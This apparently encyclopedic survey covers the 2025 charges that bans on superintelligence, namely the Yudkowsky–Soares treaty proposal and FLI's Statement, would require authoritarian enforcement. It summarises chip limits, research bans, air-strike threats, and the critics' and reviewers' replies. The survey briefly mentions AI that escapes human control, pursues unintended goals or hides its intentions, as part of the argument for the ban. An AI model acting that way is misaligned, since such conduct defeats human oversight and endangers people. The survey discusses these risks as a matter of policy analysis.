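# Authoritarianism charges against the 2025 calls to prohibit superintelligence

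## What a ban on superintelligence would forbid, and why its enforcement was already disputed

In the autumn of 2025 two groups asked governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed an international treaty in their September book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's. On October 22 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that had already campaigned for limits on AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence (the Statement), which more than 134,000 people have since signed. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers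 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists extinction as one of several dangers, along with the loss of civil liberties.

Critics of the two proposals also fear for civil liberties, but they see the threat in the ban itself, which they argued nobody could enforce without creating unaccountable, coercive power. This authoritarianism charge has several versions. Some critics picture a world authority that no electorate can dismiss. Others picture one approved laboratory doing the research that everyone else must give up, or police raiding programmers and owners of computer chips. A proposal can be open to one of these objections and not the others, depending on what it would forbid and who would enforce it.

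### What the rule would cover

The definition of superintelligence above comes from the preamble to the Statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in full in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, defines it in slightly different words, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Neither definition, taken alone, covers chatbots or self-driving cars.

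An inspector cannot measure the intelligence of a system that nobody has built yet. Scher and colleagues concede that the field has no reliable way to predict when an AI will acquire dangerous abilities, and they conclude that governments should set limits well short of the danger. In practice that means limiting something countable, usually through a compute threshold, which caps the number of calculations used to train a model or the number of chips in one place. Such a cap also restricts many projects that would never have produced a superintelligence. Much of the argument about liberty concerns these wider limits, since hardly anyone claims a right to build superintelligence.

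Calls to restrain AI also differ in how the restraint ends:

- A pause has a fixed length. FLI's request in March 2023 for a halt of at least six months is the best-known example.
- A conditional prohibition has no end date but lapses once the world meets stated conditions. The Statement is one: its signatories want the ban to last until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
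- A permanent ban has neither a date nor conditions. The computer scientist Bill Joy, in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), held up the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as a model of this sort.
- A licensing regime lets work go ahead once a developer has satisfied a regulator. FLI and the advocacy group Encode Justice published a joint letter in October 2023 under the title *AI Licensing for a Better Future*.

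FLI alone has therefore backed three of the four in under three years, which is one reason critics and supporters often mean different things by "a ban". The same confusion arose in a debate that the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in 2023 among people worried about AI. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reports that participants could not agree on what they meant by a pause, though many imagined a ban on the largest models and perhaps a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration for smaller ones.

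### One premise, two conclusions

Most laws, such as those against burglary, can do good even if many offenders are never caught. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence think the ban would be different because a single violation anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, a ban that exempted one country or one army would protect nobody.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about other countries, they estimate that the next developer would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore insist on global enforcement.

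The authoritarianism charge starts from the same premise, that a single exception would defeat the ban. If so, the enforcer cannot tolerate a holdout state, a secret laboratory or, if the necessary hardware becomes cheap enough, a private person in a garage. It must be able to inspect any place and overrule anyone. On this reasoning, the more dangerous superintelligence is, the more power its opponents must give the enforcer.

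But the fact that a rule must apply everywhere does not determine who must enforce it. A hundred and ninety governments, each policing its own territory under a treaty and admitting the others' inspectors, could in principle enforce it as widely as a world agency with its own police. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether governments could do this reliably for decades.

### What "authoritarian" could mean here

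The word does a lot of work in this dispute, and people use it for quite different complaints. Four questions help to separate them.

If a parliament passes a ban, voters can remove its members at the next election, but the directors of an international agency may answer to a handful of governments, or to none in particular.

Inspectors enforcing a ban might visit a few hundred large data centres. They might also track every advanced chip, interview researchers, or search home computers, and each step would mean monitoring far more people.

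**What force or punishment is used?** The range runs from fines and export controls through prison sentences to military attack.

A law banning superintelligence may expire, or a legislature may repeal it, and a treaty may let its members leave. But an authority that alone judges whether the conditions for lifting a ban are met could keep its powers for good.

How harshly a ban is enforced doesn't determine whether it can be undone. A newly elected majority can repeal a national law that carries long prison terms, while an agency that never arrests anyone may be impossible to dissolve.

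### Two neighbouring objections

Critics often mix the authoritarianism charge with two others. They argue that a ban is unworkable because states will cheat, chips will spread, and research will continue in secret. They also argue that a ban would give China the lead in AI.

In 2023, several objectors held both that a global ban would probably fail and that it would be tyrannical if it succeeded. The two claims are consistent, but they describe different outcomes. A treaty that everyone ignores does not create a world police state, though a failing ban could still do harm, for instance by provoking governments into harsher measures. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the feasibility and the desirability of restraint as separate hard questions, especially between countries.

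The worry about China is strongest when a country stops alone. A rule that also binds China answers part of it, but Scher and colleagues admit that even their worldwide agreement would give up the American lead. Answering one of the three objections can also strengthen another. Stricter enforcement, meant to make the ban workable or ensure that China complies, gives the enforcer more power and so strengthens the authoritarianism charge, while looser enforcement revives the objections about workability and China.

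### The dispute before 2025

This dispute predates modern AI. In 2000, Joy proposed that humanity give up dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and conceded that verification would mean giving up some privacy and freedom of action. The Extropy Institute replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that the plan was unworkable and unethical, and that it would "result in authoritarian control while still failing to achieve its purpose".

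In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included every key developer. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter also objected to unaccountable power, complaining that "unelected tech leaders" were making decisions that belonged to everyone. It said little about coercion, and a six-month halt by a few companies would have required little.

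Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this far too little. Within days, TIME published his *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which called for a moratorium on large training runs that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and to track every GPU sold. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and to lower the cap as algorithms improve. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

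In the essay, Yudkowsky answered some of the four questions more clearly than others. He was very explicit about force and fairly explicit about surveillance, saying that the state would track the hardware. He did not say who would decide, beyond calling for multinational agreements. He also set no conditions for ending the moratorium, but he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, which implies that the moratorium might end one day.

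Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people work on AI risk, immediately objected to the air strikes. One objection was that Yudkowsky would use force against countries that had never joined the agreement, which goes beyond enforcing a treaty on its members. Defenders replied that military force would come only after diplomacy and sanctions. They also cited Israel's attacks on an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. A critic noted that in both cases a nuclear power had struck a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore poor guides to what would happen if the data centre were in China or Russia.

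The argument moved from war to tyranny during the forum's pause debate that September. Opponents of a global pause made a case that, put together from its several versions, runs roughly like this:

1. A country that stays outside a pause, or cheats, could gain enormous wealth and military strength. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where the rewards for breaking ranks are much smaller.
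2. A lasting pause therefore needs an authority that can compel unwilling states, possibly by war.
3. Training an AI of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, as chips and algorithms improve. The authority would have to watch smaller and smaller computers, and eventually stop researchers from sharing ideas.
4. A temporary pause could easily become indefinite, because nobody can prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 ended up as part of a plan to close every plant.
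5. An authority with such powers might never give them up, and permanent global tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion is that a global pause, if it worked, would raise the risk of permanent tyranny, and that anyone proposing a pause must show that the danger from AI is greater. The opponents claimed that a long pause would fail without a police state, not that its advocates wanted one.

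The third premise has held up best, and advocates of a ban largely accept it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 of those chips in five years. They agree that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable. To keep it from ever becoming necessary, they propose restricting research, which would shift the burden from computer owners to researchers.

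The first two premises are weaker, because they assume that a government that cheats would win. Yudkowsky believes that no one can truly own a superintelligence and that it would kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that agreed with him would have no reason to defect. Governments that disagreed might, and no one knows how many of those there would be. Supporters of a pause also objected that the term "global governance" was too broad. It could mean an international body with its own army or a standard treaty with inspectors from several countries, and the chance of tyranny is surely different under each. They added that most states would abandon a pause sooner than accept totalitarian rule to preserve it.

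Whether a pause is worth the risk of tyranny depends largely on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is. At least one opponent put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if a global pause succeeded, and the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at 1 or 2 percent. On those figures a pause would add far more risk than it removed, but someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom would readily accept the risk of tyranny. All of these estimates rest mostly on judgement.

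A narrower version of the argument does not depend on a world government. dsj, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum who had advised the US government on chip export controls, argued that strict control over the world's computing power could by itself help lock in authoritarian rule, especially while democracies were weakening. Whoever ran the controls would hold a resource on which the whole economy depended. dsj also rejected advocates' frequent comparison of AI chips to uranium. Uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity, and a government can guard it without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have countless lawful uses, and after months of looking, dsj had found no technical way to block only the dangerous ones while preserving other users' privacy.

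Critics raised similar fears about rules much milder than a ban. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI research group fast.ai, criticized proposals for standards that developers would have to meet. It warns that if AI does become powerful enough to be catastrophic, regulating the models themselves could create "a power imbalance so severe that it leads to the destruction of society". According to dsj, some export controls and some duties on sellers to know their customers were justifiable, but the risks grew with the severity of the controls.

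## September 2025: the book's treaty proposal and the first charges against it

Yudkowsky and Soares spend most of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the danger and much less on the treaty. Some of the passages that matter most for liberty are in their long online supplement. The Decoder reported in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* that Yudkowsky told the New York Times he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. Anything else, he said, would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

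Their argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction starts from how AI is built. Engineers grow a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will end up pursuing. A superintelligence made this way would probably pursue something no one intended. Their definition of superintelligence is close to the Statement's. It would use the world's resources for its own purpose, and humanity would die as a side effect. Since there would be no chance to try again, they conclude that governments should prevent anyone from building one.

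### Chips and research papers

The book first demands that governments move all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs into places where observers from several treaty powers could monitor it. Small holdings would be exempt, up to a limit that the book suggests setting at about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, to stay well short of the danger. Keeping nine in a garage, unmonitored by "the international authority", would be illegal. In *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these passages at length and admits that the number seemed insane at first. On reflection, Mowshowitz decided that anyone who objects only to the number has accepted the principle and is arguing about where to set the limit.

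The supplement addresses objections to the limit on a page headed *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. The authors answer that they are, and that they also want a research ban. They measure the limit in H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that cost around $30,000 each in mid-2025, so anyone breaking the rule would need at least $270,000 worth of hardware. They argue that a few people lose interesting projects if the limit is too low, but everyone dies if it is too high, so they see no point in finding out exactly how large a safe cluster could be.

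The monitoring looks light at first. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another part of the supplement, points out that the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, draw as much power as a small city and are visible from orbit. A government that hid a data centre inside a mountain and ran it on diesel would need about one tanker of fuel a day for 10,000 chips, and twenty a day for 200,000. Stopping the production of new chips is easier still. Only a few firms can make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and they depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A country starting from scratch would probably need more than a decade to copy that supply chain.

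But all of this evidence is about very large sites. The authors think states could find every relevant data centre so long as a cutting-edge AI takes more than 100,000 chips to train, but they would set the legal limit at eight. By their figure, one chip uses about as much electricity as an American home, so an illegal cluster of nine would use about as much as nine homes, and no satellite would find it. To enforce the limit, governments would have to keep track of individual chips and eventually send someone to ask where missing ones had gone. The search would be narrow because few private individuals own such chips, but unlike the inspection of a giant data centre, it would be a search of private premises.

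It is also unclear whether the treaty would have to restrict ordinary computers. A contributor to the supplement wrote in an online discussion that having to ban top-of-the-line consumer GPUs would be "not so bad," but that banning laptops would be very costly or impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares's second demand is to make it illegal to continue publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. They write in the supplement that even if nobody built another language model, people could study the existing ones and find algorithms efficient enough to evade the monitors. They estimate that hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to improve AI algorithms, though they allow that a conservative count could be much higher.

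They suggest several ways to restrain these people besides an outright prohibition. Governments could require an export licence before anyone shares or publishes certain work. Scientists could adopt a voluntary ban, as biologists did for some genetic experiments after the Asilomar conference of 1975. States could pay researchers to work on something harmless, as the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Anyone who carried on anyway would lose funding and be shunned by respectable colleagues.

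The milder items on this list weaken the charge of harsh policing, because a government can pay or shun a researcher without arresting anyone. But the authors do not expect these measures to be enough. They think legal restrictions are very likely to be necessary because companies can make so much money from AI. A legal ban on publication is the most intrusive measure in the plan, and it would apply even to people who own no special hardware.

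The proposal should be clearer about how much ordinary AI would survive. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast conversation with Jon Bateman, Soares said that nobody would need to give up ChatGPT, self-driving cars or narrow medical AI. Yet he and Yudkowsky write in the supplement that, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie, preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". The two statements are compatible if people may keep the systems they have, and perhaps build specialised ones, but may not build better general ones. An official would have to decide whether a new medical model counted as specialised, and would therefore hold a good deal of power over the industry.

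The authors say less about who would make such decisions. The observers would come from several signatory powers, which sounds like a treaty among states rather than a world police force. The supplement also contains *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the authors offer as an illustration, saying they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues published a fuller draft that November.

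Yudkowsky and Soares write of a ban that holds off superintelligence for decades, and suggest that eighty years might well be enough. They also concede that a ban would be harsher if governments delayed it. Their plan assumes that governments stop AI development soon, while dangerous projects still need enormous numbers of chips. They write that plans without this assumption have "higher costs to personal freedoms" and a greater chance of failure. Opponents of a pause had made much the same point in 2023, as a reason never to start one.

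### A country that refuses

The book keeps the air strikes of Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay but puts several steps before them. In its hypothetical case, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all take the danger seriously, but another nuclear power thinks it childish nonsense and starts building a large data centre. The four tell that country that the project frightens them and ask it to stop. They then warn that if it goes ahead they will have to destroy the data centre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional air strikes, even if the country threatens nuclear retaliation. They also offer it membership of the treaty, with the same chip monitoring and the same rights as every other signatory.

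The treaty's equal terms distinguish it from the nuclear order that Yudkowsky and Soares hold up as an example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and forbids all its other members from having nuclear weapons. Under the book's treaty, nobody could have a superintelligence, and foreign observers would watch American and Chinese data centres along with everyone else's, so a critic could not fairly complain that powerful countries had exempted themselves. But the signatories would still be ready to bomb a country that had never agreed to the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares want the signatories to explain that they are acting out of terror for their own lives and not to force compliance, but the country being bombed probably would not see much difference.

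In the supplement, under the heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, the authors defend this scheme partly by citing precedent. They write that the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons offer some guidance on verifying compliance. They add that humanity has managed the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well for eighty years, and that in June 2025 the United States carried out a limited strike on Iran to disrupt its ability to make them.

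The three kinds of treaty are much better precedents for the limits on chips than for the limits on research. Standing agencies send inspectors to nuclear and chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining it. A large data centre resembles a uranium enrichment plant, since both are big and expensive and use a lot of power. Research on algorithms is more like biology, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building.

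The strike on Iran is also an awkward example because the United States acted on its own judgement, without authority from any international body. The strike does show that a government can attack a facility it fears without setting off a world war. But it also shows that enforcement may in practice mean a great power losing patience and acting alone, which is unlikely to reassure people who worry about unaccountable power.

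Yudkowsky and Soares expect force to be rare, because they think leaders who understood the danger would comply for their own sakes. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them on its enemies. They write that people who expect a country to cheat are picturing a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They accept that some government might take that bet, but argue that none would race to build a machine that it expected to kill its own leaders and their children. They rely on deterrence to stop a leader who remained unconvinced. If the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all made clear that they would treat such a project as a threat to their lives, even a sceptic probably wouldn't risk it.

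On this account, the amount of coercion depends on how many governments accept the argument. The treaty would need little force abroad if nearly all of them agreed, but if thirty did not, the coalition would have to keep threatening those countries for decades. The authors acknowledge they don't know whether leaders will believe them.

Persuading leaders would also do little about dissenters at home. The authors expect that a research ban would not stop everyone, and they note that a few prominent scientists and executives have already called the destruction of humanity acceptable for the sake of progress. A government that believed the book would have strong reason to police such people closely.

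Bateman pressed Soares on the hardest case, in which the country that defects is North Korea, India or Pakistan and has nuclear weapons of its own. Soares replied that nations should never reach the point of war if they handle the diplomacy properly, and described a series of defences:

1. Every country realises that building a superintelligence is against its own interest.
2. The treaty's monitoring catches a violation, and whatever mechanisms the treaty contains shut the project down.
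3. Other countries sabotage the project without violence. Soares's example was Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme.
4. If all of this fails, they use military force as a last resort.

Soares thought that announcing the fourth step clearly in advance would make it less likely. He said countries should say openly that they regard superintelligence as at least as bad as nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. Bateman added that a limited strike might stay limited if the attackers could convince the target that they did not want to overthrow its government. But he also pointed out that Stuxnet, Soares's own example, had bought time, and that Israel and the United States later attacked Iran by conventional means anyway. That was the step Soares hoped to avoid. He agreed that the virus had been a delaying action,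 and said that one should start with such actions.

Bateman also asked why poorer countries should sign, since a freeze would keep the United States in first place, with China a little behind and everyone else at the bottom. Soares saw no reason to stop other nations from catching up to today's chatbots and self-driving cars, as long as someone checked that their new chips were not being used to develop smarter-than-human AI. The United States could even let them use some of its own chips remotely. That would be generous, but it would also make those countries rely on American data centres, a milder form of the dependence that dsj had feared in 2023.

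Soares's preferred precedent was the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to stop using them, and the ozone layer began to heal. The ban is a good example of states giving up a profitable product together without creating a tyranny. But it was a much easier case, because manufacturers had substitutes and nobody thought that a country making illegal refrigerants might dominate the world.

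### What reviewers made of the enforcement

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, made the authoritarianism charge more directly than any other reviewer. His review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), lists the chip limit, the research ban and the air strikes, then quotes the authors' assurance that these would make little difference to most people's daily lives or to state power. Chilson calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". He argues that a complete ban on research into a useful general-purpose technology, enforced by "militarized international bodies", would put the whole world on a permanent wartime footing.

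What Yudkowsky and Soares wrote supports some of this criticism. Their supplement does describe the aim as ending nearly all AI research, and the remark about state power is hard to defend. Governments already classify some research and bomb some foreign facilities, so perhaps they mean that they are asking to extend existing powers to a new field. Even so, a general power to forbid publication in a large part of computer science would add considerably to those powers.

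Other parts of the charge go beyond the proposal. The book leaves destroying a data centre to the signatory states and does not call for an international army. It also proposes monitoring existing AI services, which people could go on using. "Permanent" is too strong because its authors speak of eighty years, although a ban that long would last for the rest of most people's lives.

Chilson objects to the book's account of the danger as well as to its treaty. He argues that language models predict text and do not steer the world towards goals of their own, and that markets and societies would resist any machine that tried to control them. If he is right, even mild enforcement would be unjustified, and readers can reject the treaty without an argument about tyranny. The charge of authoritarianism matters more to readers who think the danger may be real.

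Chilson's warning later in the review is more useful for those readers. He says that talk of inevitable extinction makes people more willing to concentrate power over AI in governments and incumbent firms. A freeze could concentrate power even if nobody intended it. Today's leading companies would keep their current products, though they would lose future ones, and no newcomer could legally overtake them.

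Mowshowitz reached the opposite verdict. He does not endorse the treaty, and argues instead that governments should build the capacity to agree on one in case they need it. But he denies that it would produce a dystopian or authoritarian world or a global government. In his view it would restrict people's practical freedom less than the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, which he says makes people show identification to use ordinary parts of the internet. (He presents this as a question the book doesn't ask, apparently overlooking the line about state power that Chilson quotes.)

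The comparison is fair for daily life, since almost nobody owns nine H100s and most people in Britain use the internet. But it leaves out the severity of enforcement, because the treaty would be backed by the threat of air strikes and Britain's age checks for websites are not. Mowshowitz also admits he does not know what governments would do in the long run about consumer GPUs or training spread across many small computers, and is betting that somebody would find an answer. His verdict on practical freedom depends heavily on what that answer is.

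Two other reviewers called the proposals "draconian" without accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of authoritarianism. Transformer's *Book Review* found the measures completely understandable given what the two believe, but complained that they hadn't explained why policymakers should choose these measures over others and had described them in the most shocking way possible. The reviewer suggested they could have pointed out that all international agreements have an implicit threat of force behind them. That is true of some arms control agreements but not of most treaties, and a softer description would not have changed what the signatories were promising to do.

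In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier traces the treaty's harshness to particular beliefs about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a single superintelligence that no other system could monitor or counter, and they expect it to improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware it has hardly matters. If AI improves more gradually, researchers can learn from each generation of systems and correct their mistakes, and the case for banning everything above eight chips becomes much weaker. Collier also reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think governments could not implement the proposals and would wreck the world economy if they did. Someone could hold both of these objections, about feasibility and economic cost, without thinking the treaty tyrannical.

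Kraus (2025) likewise does not object to the treaty on grounds of liberty in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Kraus thinks less drastic measures could prove valuable, particularly if giving AI safe goals turns out to be fairly easy. Both reviews still bear indirectly on the charge of authoritarianism, because a restriction is easier to call oppressive if a lighter one would have worked. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that no lighter restriction would work.

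*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argued that the treaty was far too weak. The reviewer, who has a background in academic social science and national security, had hoped to read about international cooperation and was disappointed by the ending. Arguing that AI will kill everyone and then asking for a treaty, the reviewer wrote, is like warning that drug cartels are about to fight a war on your street and asking the homeowners' association to condemn violence. "A treaty cannot do the thing they ask," the reviewer wrote, comparing the authors' optimism to that behind the Kellogg-Briand Pact, in which governments renounced war a decade before the Second World War.

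The reviewer was also surprised that a book that makes so many nuclear comparisons never mentions the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body supervise all nuclear projects and make sure nobody could build a bomb, after which the United States would destroy its own bombs. The plan failed, even though the reviewer considers the circumstances then much more favourable than today's.

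When a reader asked for an alternative that would work, the reviewer offered two that would at least match the size of the threat. One was to create a world government and have it ban AI. The other was to force everyone who knows how to build AI into a kind of technology-free monastery, and to hunt down those who refused with ten times the ferocity that followed the September 11 attacks. The reviewer said governments would have to accept any risk of nuclear war with China that either plan carried, but did not expect either to succeed. Readers replied that a few large powers could agree to destroy any data centre they were not allowed to monitor, which would take far less effort than building a world government. Others thought a treaty would make stricter measures easier to accept later.

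This reviewer does not object to Yudkowsky and Soares's motives or accuse anyone of wanting tyranny. But the review supports a central claim of the authoritarianism charge, that a ban strong enough for the danger described would need something like a world state. The nuclear record gives that claim some support. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, a result that may be tolerable and that Yudkowsky and Soares treat as encouraging. But their own argument implies that not even one country can be allowed to build a superintelligence.

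Their best answer is that they are trying to buy time. They write in the supplement that an imperfect research ban would still slow progress and should not be rejected for being imperfect. A treaty that aims at delay can tolerate some secret research, so it needs much less intrusive policing than one that promises complete prevention. But it might fail, and they believe a single failure is enough to cause the catastrophe they want to prevent.

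### Peter Thiel and the one-world state

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, had been making a broader argument since before the book came out. According to Transformer, Yudkowsky had introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, who became their first major backer. In June 2025 Thiel gave an interview to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, and in September and October he gave four off-the-record lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. The Washington Post and the Guardian reported on recordings of the lectures.

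Thiel uses Christian language, in which Armageddon stands for the catastrophe people fear and the Antichrist for a ruler who gains power by promising to prevent it. Without the theology, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Modern technology has given people good reason to fear catastrophe, whether from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, climate change or AI.
2. These dangers cross borders, so the usual remedy is some form of world government. In the case of AI, it would have to control the world's computers.
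3. Frightened people will hand power to whoever promises them peace and safety.
4. A world state that gained power in this way would halt scientific and technological progress, and it would be totalitarian, with no rival to check it and nowhere for its subjects to flee.
5. People should therefore fear that state at least as much as the catastrophes it promises to prevent.

AI appears only in the first two premises, as one example among several. The other premises are about politics, and Thiel could make the same argument about climate change without mentioning AI. He does apply it to climate activists. According to press reports, he told the audience that the Antichrist of an earlier age would have been an evil scientist, while today's would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, someone like Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky.

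The description fits Yudkowsky poorly. The book calls for an end to one line of research, and his co-author told Bateman that medical AI could continue and might lead to miracle cures. Yudkowsky does fit the argument in another way, because he talks constantly about the end of the world and wants a rule that applies everywhere. Thiel's second premise determines whether this leads to a world state. The book tries to show that a world state can be avoided by proposing a treaty that would leave national governments in place and have them inspect one another. Nobody would need to control every computer, at least while dangerous training still takes thousands of specialised chips.

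Douthat put the best-known objection to Thiel directly. A ruler who wanted to control the whole world would want the surveillance and military technology that Thiel has helped fund, so Thiel might be hastening what he warns about. Thiel replied that he didn't think he was doing that. The objection exposes a gap in the fourth premise, that halting technology is the mark of tyranny, though it doesn't refute any of the five. A totalitarian state could make excellent use of advanced AI, and an effective ban would deny it that tool.

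A later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, disputes the second premise, though in defence of a different plan, under which the United States and China would each know where all the AI chips are. It retells a story about a Washington insider who found Silicon Valley maddening to work with, because whenever the insider suggested a seemingly obvious regulatory framework, the technology people protested that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The story proves little by itself, but governments do regulate many dangerous goods that cross borders, mostly without a common government.

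Thiel's third premise can be tested against history. If fear of catastrophe reliably produced a world state, it should have done so in 1946. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were recent, prominent scientists were telling the public that the choice was between one world and none, and the American government had proposed the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and governments did not sign the much looser Non-Proliferation Treaty until more than twenty years later.

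## October 2025: the Statement, the charge of unchecked global power and the signatories' replies

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, five weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book had specified who would inspect data centres and what would happen to a country that refused, but the *Statement* left both questions open. Its demand is a single 30-word sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public gives its "strong" support.

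The Statement named no enforcer or penalty, set no compute threshold, proposed no treaty, and didn't say whether it was addressed to one government or all of them. Judging how much coercion it would involve therefore requires assuming some means of enforcement, and both sides more or less did this over the following days.

The two conditions are just as vague, because FLI did not say who would judge when scientists had reached a consensus, or how much of the public, in which countries, would have to agree. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post about the Statement asked whether any technology since fire had passed such a test, and suspected that it was an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. The requirement for public consent gives that suspicion some basis. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on a nuclear power station it had already built. Slightly more than half of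 the voters said no, and the ban that followed is still in force. Few people would call that ban authoritarian, but it shows that a lack of public approval can keep a technology out of use for decades.

FLI was also inconsistent about what the ban covers. Its press release set the threshold at "most cognitive tasks", which is lower than the "essentially all" in the Statement's preamble. A system could meet the lower threshold and still fail at much of what people do, so a law based on the press release would take effect earlier and stop more research.

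### Who signed, and what they thought they were signing

About 800 people had signed by the launch, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid the foundations of modern AI, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Other signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; the Pope's adviser on AI; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The count passed 15,000 on the first day and had nearly reached 65,000 when the Future of Life Institute published its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The newsletter also lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. A later tally of 71,390 included 5,000 names that the campaign group Ekō had collected for the same petition. The total has since passed 134,000.

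Such a mixed group would have trouble agreeing on an enforcer. Beck co-wrote a novel, *Agenda 21* (2012), in which a United Nations plan ends American freedom. Mary Robinson, another early signatory, is a former president of Ireland and a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

The signatories did not agree that they were asking for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This is an odd description of a text that calls for a "prohibition", but a safety requirement that no developer can yet meet does have the effect of a ban until one does. Bengio wrote about how to advance safely towards superintelligence, which implies that he expects the ban to end. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary"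 and presumably would accept a permanent ban. Nate Soares also signed, though he would have worded the Statement differently.

In CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, Max Tegmark, FLI's president and an MIT professor, hinted at how the organisers expected the Statement to work. He said he had written to the heads of all the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. He sympathised with them, because each believed their company had to keep going or be overtaken. He therefore wanted to stigmatise the race until "the U.S. government just steps in".

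Beatrice Fihn, one of FLI's early signatories, led the campaign behind the 2017 UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. The treaty's supporters also hoped to succeed largely through stigma. Stigma is one of the least authoritarian tools available, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. Tegmark was counting on a government to act after stigma had had its effect, but he did not describe what it would do.

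### What the poll asked

FLI published a survey alongside the Statement and presented it as evidence that the public agreed. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, weighted the results to match the population, and put the margin of error at 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

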